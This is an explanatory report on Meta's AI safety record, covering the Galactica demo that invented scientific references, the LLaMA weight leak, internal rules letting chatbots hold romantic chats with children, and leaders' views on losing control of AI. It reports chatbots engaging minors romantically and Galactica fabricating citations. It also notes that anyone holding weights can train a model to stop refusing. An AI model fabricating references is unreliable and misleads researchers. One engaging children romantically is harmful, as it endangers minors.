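# Meta's AI safety record: Galactica, the LLaMA leak, the chatbot guidelines and its leaders' views on existential risk

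## Meta's AI work and the argument its record is used in

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has run an artificial intelligence laboratory since 2013 and is one of the largest developers of AI. Three episodes are often cited in arguments about whether AI companies take enough care. In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model for writing scientific text, on the open web and withdrew it within three days. In early 2023, the files for its LLaMA model, which Meta had meant for approved researchers, spread across the internet. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta rulebook allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

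For most of that time Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed the fear that AI might take over, and many readers interpret the episodes with his views in mind. By November 2026 LeCun had left, and Meta's new head of AI was warning that humanity might lose control of the technology.

### Language models and how companies release them

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. A procedure then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write by repeatedly predicting a piece and adding it to the text. A chatbot does the same with text in the form of a dialogue.

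Those internal numbers are the model's weights, and they hold everything it has learned. Muse Spark Open, a model Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion of them. Weights are ordinary computer files, so anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without its maker's involvement, or train it further and change how it behaves.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It also hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually add a second stage of training to teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. But the refusals depend on the model's weights, so someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

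The manner of release matters because a company can switch off a website if it discovers a problem, but it can't recall a file that others have copied. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website or an app. In a gated release, it gives the weights to approved applicants under a licence. In an open-weight release, it publishes them for anyone. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) explains that people can then download the model free, run it on their own equipment and modify it.

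Press coverage often blurs these categories by using the phrase "open source". Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) described LLaMA as released under an open source licence, but Meta was vetting applicants and barring commercial use. The difference matters here because a model can leak only if access to it was restricted.

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or invented, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. Such errors are natural for a model trained to predict text, because it learns form best, and a made-up reference can have exactly the form of a real one. Hallucinations are a serious defect in a tool for scientists, though they do no harm in a poem.

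A companion chatbot has a persona and is meant for friendship, role-play or romance. Meta calls its own "AI characters" and offers them inside apps that teenagers already use. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts argued in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that minors should be kept off Meta's chatbots. He cited a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions at least once (Markey, 2025). That figure covers companions from every company, not just Meta's.

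### Who ran AI at Meta

LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, helped found Facebook AI Research (FAIR, now short for Fundamental AI Research) in 2013. He stepped down as its director in 2018 (Fortune, 2025) and stayed on as chief AI scientist while others managed the laboratory. His successor, Jérôme Pesenti, left in mid-2022. Meta (2022) announced at the time that FAIR would move into Reality Labs Research, part of its virtual-reality business, and named LeCun as one of three leaders alongside Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes. Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, directed the research division from 2023.

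The same announcement described FAIR's method as "research excellence, open science, and broad collaboration". This is how universities work, with people publishing early and letting others find the faults. Meta's research side produced both Galactica and LLaMA, and The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, credits FAIR with the first LLaMA.

Meta's chatbots came from a different group. On 27 February 2023, three days after LLaMA's release, Zuckerberg announced a product group for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. It was led by Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020, according to Axios. Fortune (2023) reported that the group would bring together dozens of employees from scattered teams and that Al-Dahle would answer to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Zuckerberg wrote that over the longer term the group would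 develop "AI personas that can help people in a variety of ways."

The group whose work included the personas reported through Meta's product side, which LeCun did not head. The organisation chart therefore shows no link between his opinions about AI takeover and the chatbot rules, and anyone who explains the rules by those opinions needs other evidence of one.

Meanwhile, FAIR was losing staff. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the original LLaMA paper's authors left within months of its publication, and in April 2025 Pineau announced that she was leaving too. Goldman (2025) reported that some insiders described the lab as "dying a slow death", while the company called the same events "a new beginning". Meta released Llama 4 that month, and the model disappointed. According to Kahn, Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise the model's published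 test scores.

According to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Zuckerberg telephoned Alexandr Wang, the young co-founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, to ask for advice. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo, mainly advising him to rely on a few very able people and be willing to start again from scratch. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, and Wang became Meta's chief AI officer.

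In a memo to staff of 30 June, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, Zuckerberg put "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to run AI products. Superintelligence here means AI that outdoes people at most mental work, and Zuckerberg promised a personal version for everyone. He also wrote that Meta AI, the company's assistant, had more than a billion monthly users. He did not mention safety or risk. The memo is mostly a list of new hires, so the omission is only weak evidence of what he wanted his staff to focus on that summer.

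Fortune (2025) reported another reshuffle in August, this time led by Wang, who by then oversaw thousands of people. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, and in November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company. Two months later he called Wang "inexperienced". Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) traced his remarks to a disagreement over whether ever-larger language models lead to superintelligence. LeCun thinks they do not. In March 2026 Meta set up another AI engineering unit outside Wang's organisation, under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Kahn noted that many observers saw this as a hedge.

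Meta released Wang's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. This was a sharp change for a company that had been the best-known American advocate of open weights for three years, but Meta did publish the weights of a smaller model in August and of a version of Muse Spark in October.

Meta now has a great deal of money at stake in these models. It spent $72.2 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend up to twice that in 2026. According to Witman, Wang recalled that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside several times to say that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Such financial pressure is part of why critics doubt that a company would hold a model back.

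### Timeline, November 2022 to November 2026

Some of the dates below come from a lawsuit that was mainly about social media. New Mexico sued Meta under a consumer protection law, and a jury found that the company had misrepresented the safety of Instagram and Facebook for young users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reported that the judge later ordered changes to Meta's platforms, including limits on how chatbots may deal with children. Meta said it would appeal.

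- 15 November 2022: Meta opens a public demo of Galactica and withdraws it within three days.
- 24 February 2023: Meta announces LLaMA and offers the weights to approved researchers.
- 27 February 2023: Zuckerberg announces the generative AI product group.
- Early March 2023: A user of the message board 4chan posts a link to LLaMA's weights.
- July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2 with downloadable weights and allows most commercial use.
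- 27 September 2023: Meta introduces its Meta AI assistant and its first AI characters; on the same day Markey writes to Zuckerberg, asking him to keep minors away from the chatbots.
- February 2025: Meta publishes a safety framework, its rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them.
- April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4.
- 30 June 2025: Zuckerberg creates Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang.
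- 14 August 2025: Reuters reports on the chatbot guidelines.
- 8 September 2025: Markey writes again and repeats his request of 2023.
- November 2025: LeCun announces that he is leaving Meta.
- January 2026: Filings in the New Mexico case make public internal Meta messages about chatbots and minors.
- 24 March 2026: The New Mexico jury orders Meta to pay $375 million.
- 8 April 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark and keeps its weights private.
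- 6 August 2026: The New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay a further $567 million and to change its platforms.
- 8 September 2026: Meta launches the Muse app, an AI agent that carries out personal tasks, in the United States.
- 12 October 2026: Meta releases Muse Wonder, the first model from Wang's organisation that it ranks with the most advanced.
- 22 November 2026: Wang writes that "superintelligence is arriving" and warns about loss of control.

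In the last entry, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Wang was referring to AI that improves itself without limits. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a post in which he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of such AI, though he also insisted that such a future was not inevitable.

### Why people cite the episodes

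Pessimists about AI, as the term is used here, think that advanced AI will very probably lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The literature calls the risk of such a catastrophe existential risk. Avoiding it would take great care from whoever builds the most capable systems, and pessimists hold that the institutions now building AI will not take that care. They offer the companies' conduct as evidence, and Meta's is convenient to cite because so much of it is public. Critics concerned with more immediate harms also judge Meta by its conduct, but they don't extend the argument to existential risk. Markey concluded from the chatbot guidelines that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety", and his letter does not mention extinction. People disagree about whether a company's failure to prevent more immediate harms is good evidence that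 it would fail to prevent a catastrophe.

The evidence comes in several kinds, but the same three questions apply to all of it. The first is whether people at Meta foresaw the trouble or had good reason to. The second is who made the decision, which could have been a research team, a product executive, Zuckerberg or nobody in particular. The third is whether the episode shows anything about Meta's readiness for much larger dangers.

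No single kind of evidence answers all of these questions. Galactica was a public demo, so outsiders could see what it got wrong but not what its makers had expected. LLaMA leaked despite Meta's limits on access, and because the terms Meta set are on record, one can ask how long anyone should have expected them to hold. The chatbot guidelines are better evidence of what Meta decided. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, along with the company's chief ethicist, according to the Reuters report published in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages on children erroneous. The guidelines don't show how often chatbots did what the rules allowed. Measuring that requires tests in which someone poses as a child and records the replies, and the results depend a good deal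 on how hard the tester pushes.

Court records are the most direct evidence of who made the decisions, because they contain messages that the senders never meant for publication, but the lawyers who chose the excerpts were trying to win a case. Leaders' public statements are evidence of what they believed about existential risk, or at least of what they wanted others to think they believed, but they are only indirect evidence of how those leaders ran a product. Only the published safety frameworks and model reports deal directly with the larger dangers, and Meta wrote them itself.

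## What the public demo of Galactica showed

Galactica came from Papers with Code, a small team at Meta AI that also ran a website linking machine-learning papers to their software. The team thought scientists had too much to read. In May 2022 researchers were posting an average of 516 papers a day to a single preprint server. A search engine can only point to papers, which someone must then read and organise. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) proposed that a language model could do the organising, and predicted that such models would become the next way people access scientific knowledge.

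### How the model worked

Most large language models of the time learned from text gathered in bulk from the web, but the Galactica team picked its sources by hand to find out whether a smaller, cleaner collection would make a better model. Scientific papers supplied 83 percent of the text. The team had 48 million of them, but only the abstracts for about 40 million. Most of the rest was computer code, textbooks, encyclopedias, and databases of molecules and proteins. The team excluded whole fields, including psychology, economics and history, from one of its main collections of papers because it doubted their quality. It trained five models, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and kept the largest small enough to run on a single server.

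In Galactica's training text, the team marked the start and end of each reference and wrote it as the cited paper's title plus an author's surname. A user could then type a sentence, add the opening marker and have the model predict which paper belonged there. The model generated the title piece by piece, like any other text, without looking anything up, so it could produce the title of a paper that doesn't exist.

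Another pair of markers enclosed step-by-step working. People solving a problem on paper leave out the steps they can do in their heads, so a model trained on ordinary text learns to leave them out too. The team added about 21,500 worked examples to fill in some of these gaps. In one demonstration about the force needed to lift a needle off water, the model rearranged the equation, then wrote a short program to do the arithmetic.

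The largest model beat several well-known rivals:

| Test | Galactica | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out a named equation | 68.2% | 49.0% (GPT-3) |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 41.3% | 35.7% (Chinchilla) |
| Competition mathematics | 20.4% | 8.8% (PaLM) |
| Questions on biomedical abstracts | 77.6% | 72.2% (previous best) |
| 57 mostly non-scientific tasks | 48.7% | 43.4% (OPT) |
| Questions that test truthfulness | 26% | 21% (OPT) |

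These were good results for Galactica, which had less than a quarter of PaLM's parameters, but the team had put practice questions for the biomedical test into the training data. Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, scored 33.6 percent on the competition problems, and Chinchilla did better than Galactica in most high-school subjects.

The truthfulness result in the last row of the table mattered most for what followed. Galactica scored highest but still got only about a quarter of the questions right. Taylor and colleagues reasonably concluded that poor training data could not be the only reason language models give false answers, since the problem remained after they had cleaned the data.

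Meta's researchers had also tested how well the model cited papers. Given a passage from a real paper with a reference removed, the largest model supplied the right one 36.6 percent of the time. This was far better than the best search tool they tested, which scored 8.2 percent, but the model still got nearly two in three references wrong.

An appendix counts invented references separately from wrong ones. The team asked a 6.7-billion-parameter model for the paper that introduced a given machine-learning method. When that paper was cited only once in the data, the model named it 13.8 percent of the time and made up a paper 54.5 percent of the time. When asked about a dataset instead, it made up a paper 62.5 percent of the time. For methods papers cited 500 times or more, it made up none. The model therefore invented references more often when the real paper was obscure, which is when a researcher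 most needs help.

The team tried to reduce invented citations by replacing paper titles with codes. For methods papers cited once, this cut the rate of invented citations to 3.5 percent, but the model then found the right paper only 1.8 percent of the time. The team kept the titles and described the trade-off.

Taylor and colleagues reported mostly good results on bias. One standard test measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, so an unbiased model would score 50. Galactica scored 60.5 and GPT-3 67.2, though Galactica did slightly worse than GPT-3 on sexual orientation and age. Galactica also tended to cite famous papers. The team wrote that Galactica would probably need additions before production use, and that a way of verifying a model's output was "critical for production applications".

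Anyone asking whether people at Meta foresaw the trouble has an unusually clear answer here. They had measured it, and they published the figures.

### From Tuesday to Thursday

The demo opened on 15 November 2022. Visitors could type a prompt and get a literature review, a wiki article, lecture notes or an answer to a question, according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). The site called the model "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe." LeCun went further in a post quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, writing that a user could type some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything."

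The site had a section on the model's limitations and, by the team's later count, four disclaimers about hallucination. It also had a filter that blocked some topics.

Within hours, scientists were posting examples of Galactica's errors. On Wednesday one of them, Dan Elton, summed it up as a project that was meant to help researchers buried in papers but would generate limitless plausible text with serious mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a persistent critic of language models, wrote that week in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, "It prevaricates. A lot."

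Meta took the demo down early on Thursday morning, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduced a post dated 17 November in which Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and said the team had "paused the demo for now", with the models still available to researchers. LeCun was less gracious, writing, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

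By Friday, Yann LeCun was defending Galactica at more length. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that he compared it to a car's driving assistant, which helps the driver but doesn't replace them. The same day, MIT Technology Review published the article that shaped how the episode is remembered, under a headline about a model that had survived only three days online. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* and Futurism's *Language Moron* repeated the three-day figure, which is right if one counts Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. In elapsed time, the demo lasted about two days, the figure Gizmodo gave.

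### What people got it to write

The most famous outputs came from silly requests. One user got a wiki article on the history of bears in space, and another got an entry on a fictional research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Gizmodo reported that the demo also produced false information about Stanford researchers who had supposedly built "gaydar" software to find gay people on Facebook.

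Galactica also made mistakes when experts asked ordinary questions about their own fields. LeCun's phrase about casual misuse doesn't fit these cases, though it fits the bears well enough, since nobody was going to believe in them. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked about several subjects he knew and said every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Some of the papers Galactica cited did not exist, and Vice reported that some carried the names of real scientists or linked to software that didn't exist. Marcus asked for a wiki article about himself and judged 85 percent of it incorrect. Researchers writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian institute that studies automated decision-making, got explanations that used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms.

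Users could see what was wrong with an answer only if they already knew the correct one. Black expected that in the long run Galactica's text would slip into real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to spot it. Scientists would then collect citations for papers they had never written, and other authors would copy those citations. He called this an era of "deep scientific fakes". In another post collected by The Algorithmic Bridge, the scientist Simon Greenhill described the tool as a great service to paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers.

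LeCun told critics that they were testing the model in a way it wasn't meant to be used. Ernest Davis, a colleague of his at New York University, answered that if Galactica's makers didn't want people to submit titles for wiki articles, the home page shouldn't invite them to. Davis's objection is hard to answer, because even the user who requested the article about bears as a joke at Meta's expense had done what the page suggested.

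The filter made matters worse. Vice reported that the computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results when he searched for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". The filter was designed to block embarrassing topics and could not check whether a statement was true. As a result, the site produced text on the benefits of eating glass but nothing on AIDS, which has an enormous medical literature.

Opinions of the model varied. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, called it "a huge milestone". Miles Cranmer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, was glad to see where it might lead, but advised people to treat it as an advanced search of incomplete secondary sources and never to trust the result as it stood. Silicon Republic reported that Enric Domingo, an engineer, supported the model at first but changed his mind when he looked into the references. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington,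 rejected the whole idea, arguing that language models have no access to truth, only to the distribution of word forms in their training text.

The posts from the demo's two days online prove that the site produced these texts and that users needed neither inside knowledge nor much effort to get them. They can't show how often it made errors, because people post failures and not dull correct answers. The team's own appendix is better evidence of error rates than the screenshots. Two days was also too short to test Black's prediction. False references take months to spread through journals, and in that time scientists might equally have learned to use the tool as Cranmer advised.

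### How Meta explained it

People at Meta have given different reasons for what happened. The week of the demo, a spokesperson told CNET that Galactica was a research experiment with no product plans and "not a source of truth". LeCun told CNET that Meta had removed the demo because the team was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". He added in an exchange with The Next Web that the literal job of academics and journalists is to avoid being fooled.

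Some of the criticism was vitriolic, and nine researchers had put their names to the paper. But LeCun's comparison of Galactica to a driving assistant is hard to reconcile with his post three days earlier, which had presented it as a tool that would do the whole job. He couldn't then fairly blame users for relying on it to do so.

Ross Taylor, the first author of the paper, gave a franker account a year later, which the software developer Simon Willison republished (Willison (2023)). Taylor said the team had eight people, about a tenth as many as other groups building large language models at the time. He wrote that they had too much to do and "lost situational awareness at launch" when they released a base model to the public "without checks". By his account, they had known roughly what critics would object to but overlooked the obvious because of the workload.

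The site had a topic filter and four disclaimers, so Taylor seems to have used "without checks" to mean that nobody had tested how the model behaved with the public, or trained it further to follow instructions. That training needs examples of what users ask for, and the team wanted a demo partly to collect them. The team also assumed good faith, expecting that it could share the model "warts and all", with warnings, and people would see what it could do. Taylor said of the disclaimers that "obviously this didn't work".

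In November 2023, Joelle Pineau, who by then ran Meta's AI research, discussed the episode with VentureBeat (2023). She described "a low-key release" of a research project that people mistook for a product. "The gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big," she said. She said Meta had taken the demo down so that people would not be misled into using it, and that the company had "probably misjudged" expectations and had failed to publish a guide to responsible use.

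She said that Meta withdrew the demo to protect users, while LeCun said that it did so to spare the team. Both motives may have played a part, but only hers amounts to admitting that the critics had a point. Her description of the release as "low-key" is also generous. It may have begun with a researcher's post and some files, as she said. But Meta helped to create the expectations it misjudged, because the public saw a website about accessing what we know about the universe and an endorsement from Meta's most famous scientist.

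Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The truthfulness test modestly supports this. But Taylor and colleagues published no comparison of how often Galactica and rival models invent references, which was the fault that caused the outcry, so it is unclear whether her claim holds for that fault.

These accounts suggest that the research side of Meta decided to launch the demo. Taylor wrote of what "we" did, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Antoine Bordes, Laurens van der Maaten and Pineau for leadership support but do not name LeCun. LeCun advertised and defended Galactica, but that does not show that he approved the launch, and no one has cited his scorn for fears of an AI takeover in explaining it.

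### Two outside diagnoses

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote about the demo the following week in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. He admired the research but saw a risk of large-scale fakery, and would have preferred that Meta release the demo "only after a more thorough assessment". He suggested limited-access trials in which outsiders could find out whether the tool was useful while the team worked on reducing harm.

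Ng also thought that distrust of Meta explained part of the reaction. Stability AI had released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with few safeguards and met little criticism. Ng thought that a company's record counts and that a company with Meta's reach should meet a higher standard, so he didn't consider the difference in treatment unfair. He praised the team for acting in good faith and withdrawing the demo quickly.

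In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, published in the journal *AI and Society*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) argue that the way Galactica works explains the gap between Meta's promotion and the model's "abysmal outputs". They also argue, on philosophical grounds, that talk of automating hypotheses is premature because language models aren't good at abduction, or reasoning from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. They worry about what would happen to science if such models did succeed in ordering its information, because discoveries often come from finding something one wasn't looking for.

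Their technical argument is the one that bears on how careful Meta was. If language models invent references because of how they work, then a larger and better-rested team would have had the same problem, and Taylor's story about workload explains less than it seems to. But since the team could not have made Galactica truthful by November, it had reason to hold back the public launch, or to promise less and show the model to fewer people. The claim about abduction is much more general, and the failure of one base model from 2022 can't settle it.

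### A careless launch and a quick retreat

On this evidence, the launch was careless. The team had its own figures on invented references, and Bender and her colleague Chirag Shah had published a critique of language models as search tools in March 2022. In August, as Vice recalled, Meta had released a demo of a chatbot, BlenderBot, that made "offensive and untrue" statements, so the company had recent experience of how the public uses such demos. A staged release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-3, was an obvious alternative. All of this was known before 15 November, and Taylor himself wrote that "we should have known better."

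Meta's defenders have a stronger case on harm. Two public registers list the episode. AI Incident Database's *Incident 399* files it under false or misleading information, marks it unintentional, and lists Meta among the parties harmed, alongside minority groups. OECD's *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022) classes it as an incident that harmed communities because false and biased text spread. Most of that text spread because critics shared it as a warning. The harm was mild, and Meta withdrew the demo within two days.

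The demo did little damage partly because it was so short, so the low harm doesn't excuse the launch. The launch can be called careless even though Meta withdrew the demo promptly. The prompt withdrawal also depended on people outside the company. Thousands of them could see what Galactica wrote, and many had the expertise and inclination to object, which is a kind of correction that a company's private decisions don't get.

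Taylor's account of how the mistake came about is the most telling evidence about the larger dangers that pessimists have in mind. He described a tired team that stopped noticing the risk, not one that weighed it and accepted it. That can happen on any project, even a dangerous one, unless someone outside the team has to approve the release, and neither Taylor nor Pineau mentioned such a person. But Galactica was a research demo with little power to hurt anyone, and a company might reasonably skip a review for it that it would insist on for something dangerous. A pessimist can conclude from the episode that good researchers under pressure overlook what they have themselves written down. It would take evidence from a case with more at stake to show whether Meta would let them do so with a dangerous system.

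### ChatGPT, and what happened to the weights

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta paused the Galactica demo. Like Galactica, ChatGPT produced fluent, confident falsehoods, but within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. People sympathetic to Meta see a double standard in how the two were received.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that ChatGPT made things up and said that this was hard to fix, but Galactica's site carried warnings too, so warnings don't explain the difference in reception. One difference was that OpenAI offered a chatbot for conversation about anything, while Meta offered a way into scientific knowledge, where a made-up reference defeats the purpose. ChatGPT had also been through the second stage of training that Galactica lacked, and Ng pointed to distrust of Meta. Pineau thought that Galactica's hallucinations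 would hardly have been news a year later.

ChatGPT's popularity shows that the public would put up with invented facts in a product it liked, but not that the inventions were harmless. The comparison makes Meta look more cautious, because it took its demo offline over a fault that OpenAI tried to reduce while keeping ChatGPT online. LeCun, however, did not sound as if he had chosen caution. In January 2023 he called ChatGPT's technology "not particularly innovative", a remark that Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, thought read like sour grapes.

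The pause closed the demo website, but Meta never withdrew the model, and its weights stayed available under a licence that forbids commercial use. In late 2026 anyone could still download the largest version from *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, its page on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. The page listed 701 downloads in the previous month. According to the page, the model is "often prone to hallucination" and a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent this. Researchers have continued to use the model for comparison. *SciDFM* (2024), a paper on a later science model, included two sizes of Galactica among its comparisons.

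Withdrawing the demo but leaving the weights up made sense if the worry was that innocent users would be misled. Someone who downloads 120 billion parameters and finds a server to run them on probably knows what a language model is, while a student with an essay due may not. But it did not prevent deliberate fraud, because paper mills could download the weights like anyone else. Meta evidently did not think the model dangerous in that way, or thought openness worth the risk.

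Pineau told VentureBeat that if she were doing it again, "we would just manage the release", and that Meta had applied the lessons to its next models. LLaMA followed three months after Galactica, and researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. When someone asked LeCun why, he replied that Meta had made Galactica available to everyone and "people threw vitriol at our face".

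## How the LLaMA weights got out and what followed

Meta's access form for LLaMA kept the public out for about a week. Meta announced the model on 24 February in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), explaining that it was limiting access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

### A small model that matched larger ones

LLaMA was a set of four base models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) described how they trained the models only on publicly available data, which left Meta free to open-source them. Two-thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and another 15 percent from a cleaned version of the same archive. Code, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5 percent each. The rest came from scientific papers and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

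Training a language model is a one-time cost for its maker, but whoever uses the model pays each time it runs, and models with more parameters cost more to run. Earlier research had calculated the best model size for a given training budget. It recommended, for example, training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Touvron and colleagues cared more about the cost of running the model, so they trained small models on far more data than that research recommended. Their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

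As a result, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it could run on a single graphics processor (GPU). The table compares scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU score | Weights in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 33.6% | Open to anyone |
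| LLaMA (smallest) | 7 billion | 35.1% | Approved applicants |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9% | Private |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 46.9% | Approved applicants |
| LLaMA (largest) | 65 billion | 63.4% | Approved applicants |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 67.5% | Private |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 69.3% | Private |

The largest LLaMA scored below the best private models on this exam, perhaps because Meta had trained it on fewer books, but it matched them on many other tests. Until then, only a few companies had their own copies of a model this good.

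Touvron and colleagues also trained the largest model to follow instructions. A very small amount of this training raised its exam score from 63.4 to 68.9 percent. Meta's researchers therefore knew before the release how little work it took to make the base model more like an assistant.

Meta's researchers tested the LLaMA models for bias, toxic language and truthfulness. The largest model answered 57 percent of a set of trick questions truthfully, against 28 percent for GPT-3, but the researchers warned that it would probably still hallucinate. It produced more toxic output than the smaller versions, even when the prompt asked for politeness. The researchers wrote that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". None of the tests measured how much LLaMA would help someone trying to do harm.

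### How the gate worked

Meta offered the weights to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, and promised to decide on applications case by case. On the GitHub page for LLaMA, it asked applicants to fill in a Google form. It emailed those it approved a download link, which they pasted into a short program that fetched the files. The licence forbade commercial use.

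From then on, the recipient had a complete copy, so the arrangement worked only if every recipient kept the files private. Suppose Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on. The chance that at least one would do so is 63 percent, and with 3,000 people it rises to 95 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why more careful vetting would only have delayed a leak.

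Meta could have kept the weights on its own machines and let researchers send questions to the model. That would have prevented this kind of leak, but it would have made the model much less useful for research. Researchers who want to know why a model produces toxic text, or how to stop it, often need to look inside it and retrain it.

### The first days of March 2023

On Thursday 2 March, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the smallest and largest LLaMA models on 4chan's technology board, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*. The Verge's account, reposted by Future Timeline as *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, dates the post to 3 March. It appeared in a thread for people trying out chatbots for role-play. A torrent lets people copy a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy for a company to remove.

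Someone then submitted the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page as a pull request, a change that anyone can propose to a public project. It was titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", and the proposed text put the link beside Meta's application form. A second pull request linked to a different set of weights.

An independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn published the transcript of an interview he gave The Verge on 6 March. He had started the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and found a working download link in one of the files that had already arrived. It was apparently the link Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model. He told everyone about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. It took him 90 minutes to put a full copy on a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people used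 it. He said he had also compiled Books3, one of the two book collections in LLaMA's training data.

Meta sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a GitHub notice saying that Meta had called one user's copy an "unauthorized distribution" of its property. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, posted the notice and warned users against uploading the weights. A Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak but told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

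### Whether it was a leak

Some people doubted that Meta minded the leak. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* asked, "Leak or PR stunt?", since the pull request with the torrent link had stayed on Meta's page for days. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later put "leak" in quotation marks in a letter to Zuckerberg and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

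There is little evidence that the leak was a stunt by Meta. The company cut off a fast download in the middle of the night and sent copyright notices to people hosting copies, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted the files to spread. Meta more likely failed to deal with the pull request than ignored it on purpose. "Leak" is a fair word because Meta had restricted access and someone passed the files on without permission.

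The download link in the torrent strongly suggests that the files came from somebody Meta had approved, and shawwn did not think that person worked there. Nobody needed to break into Meta's servers, because Meta had sent the weights out itself. The leak is therefore poor evidence of whether Meta could prevent the theft of a dangerous model that it meant to keep secret. It is much better evidence about Meta's judgement, because Meta said it was restricting access to prevent misuse, but chose a restriction that one careless or defiant recipient could permanently undo.

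### The senators' letter

Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, and Hawley's office published the full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They called the spread of the weights regrettable but predictable, and alleged that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They argued that Meta "must have anticipated the potential for abuse."

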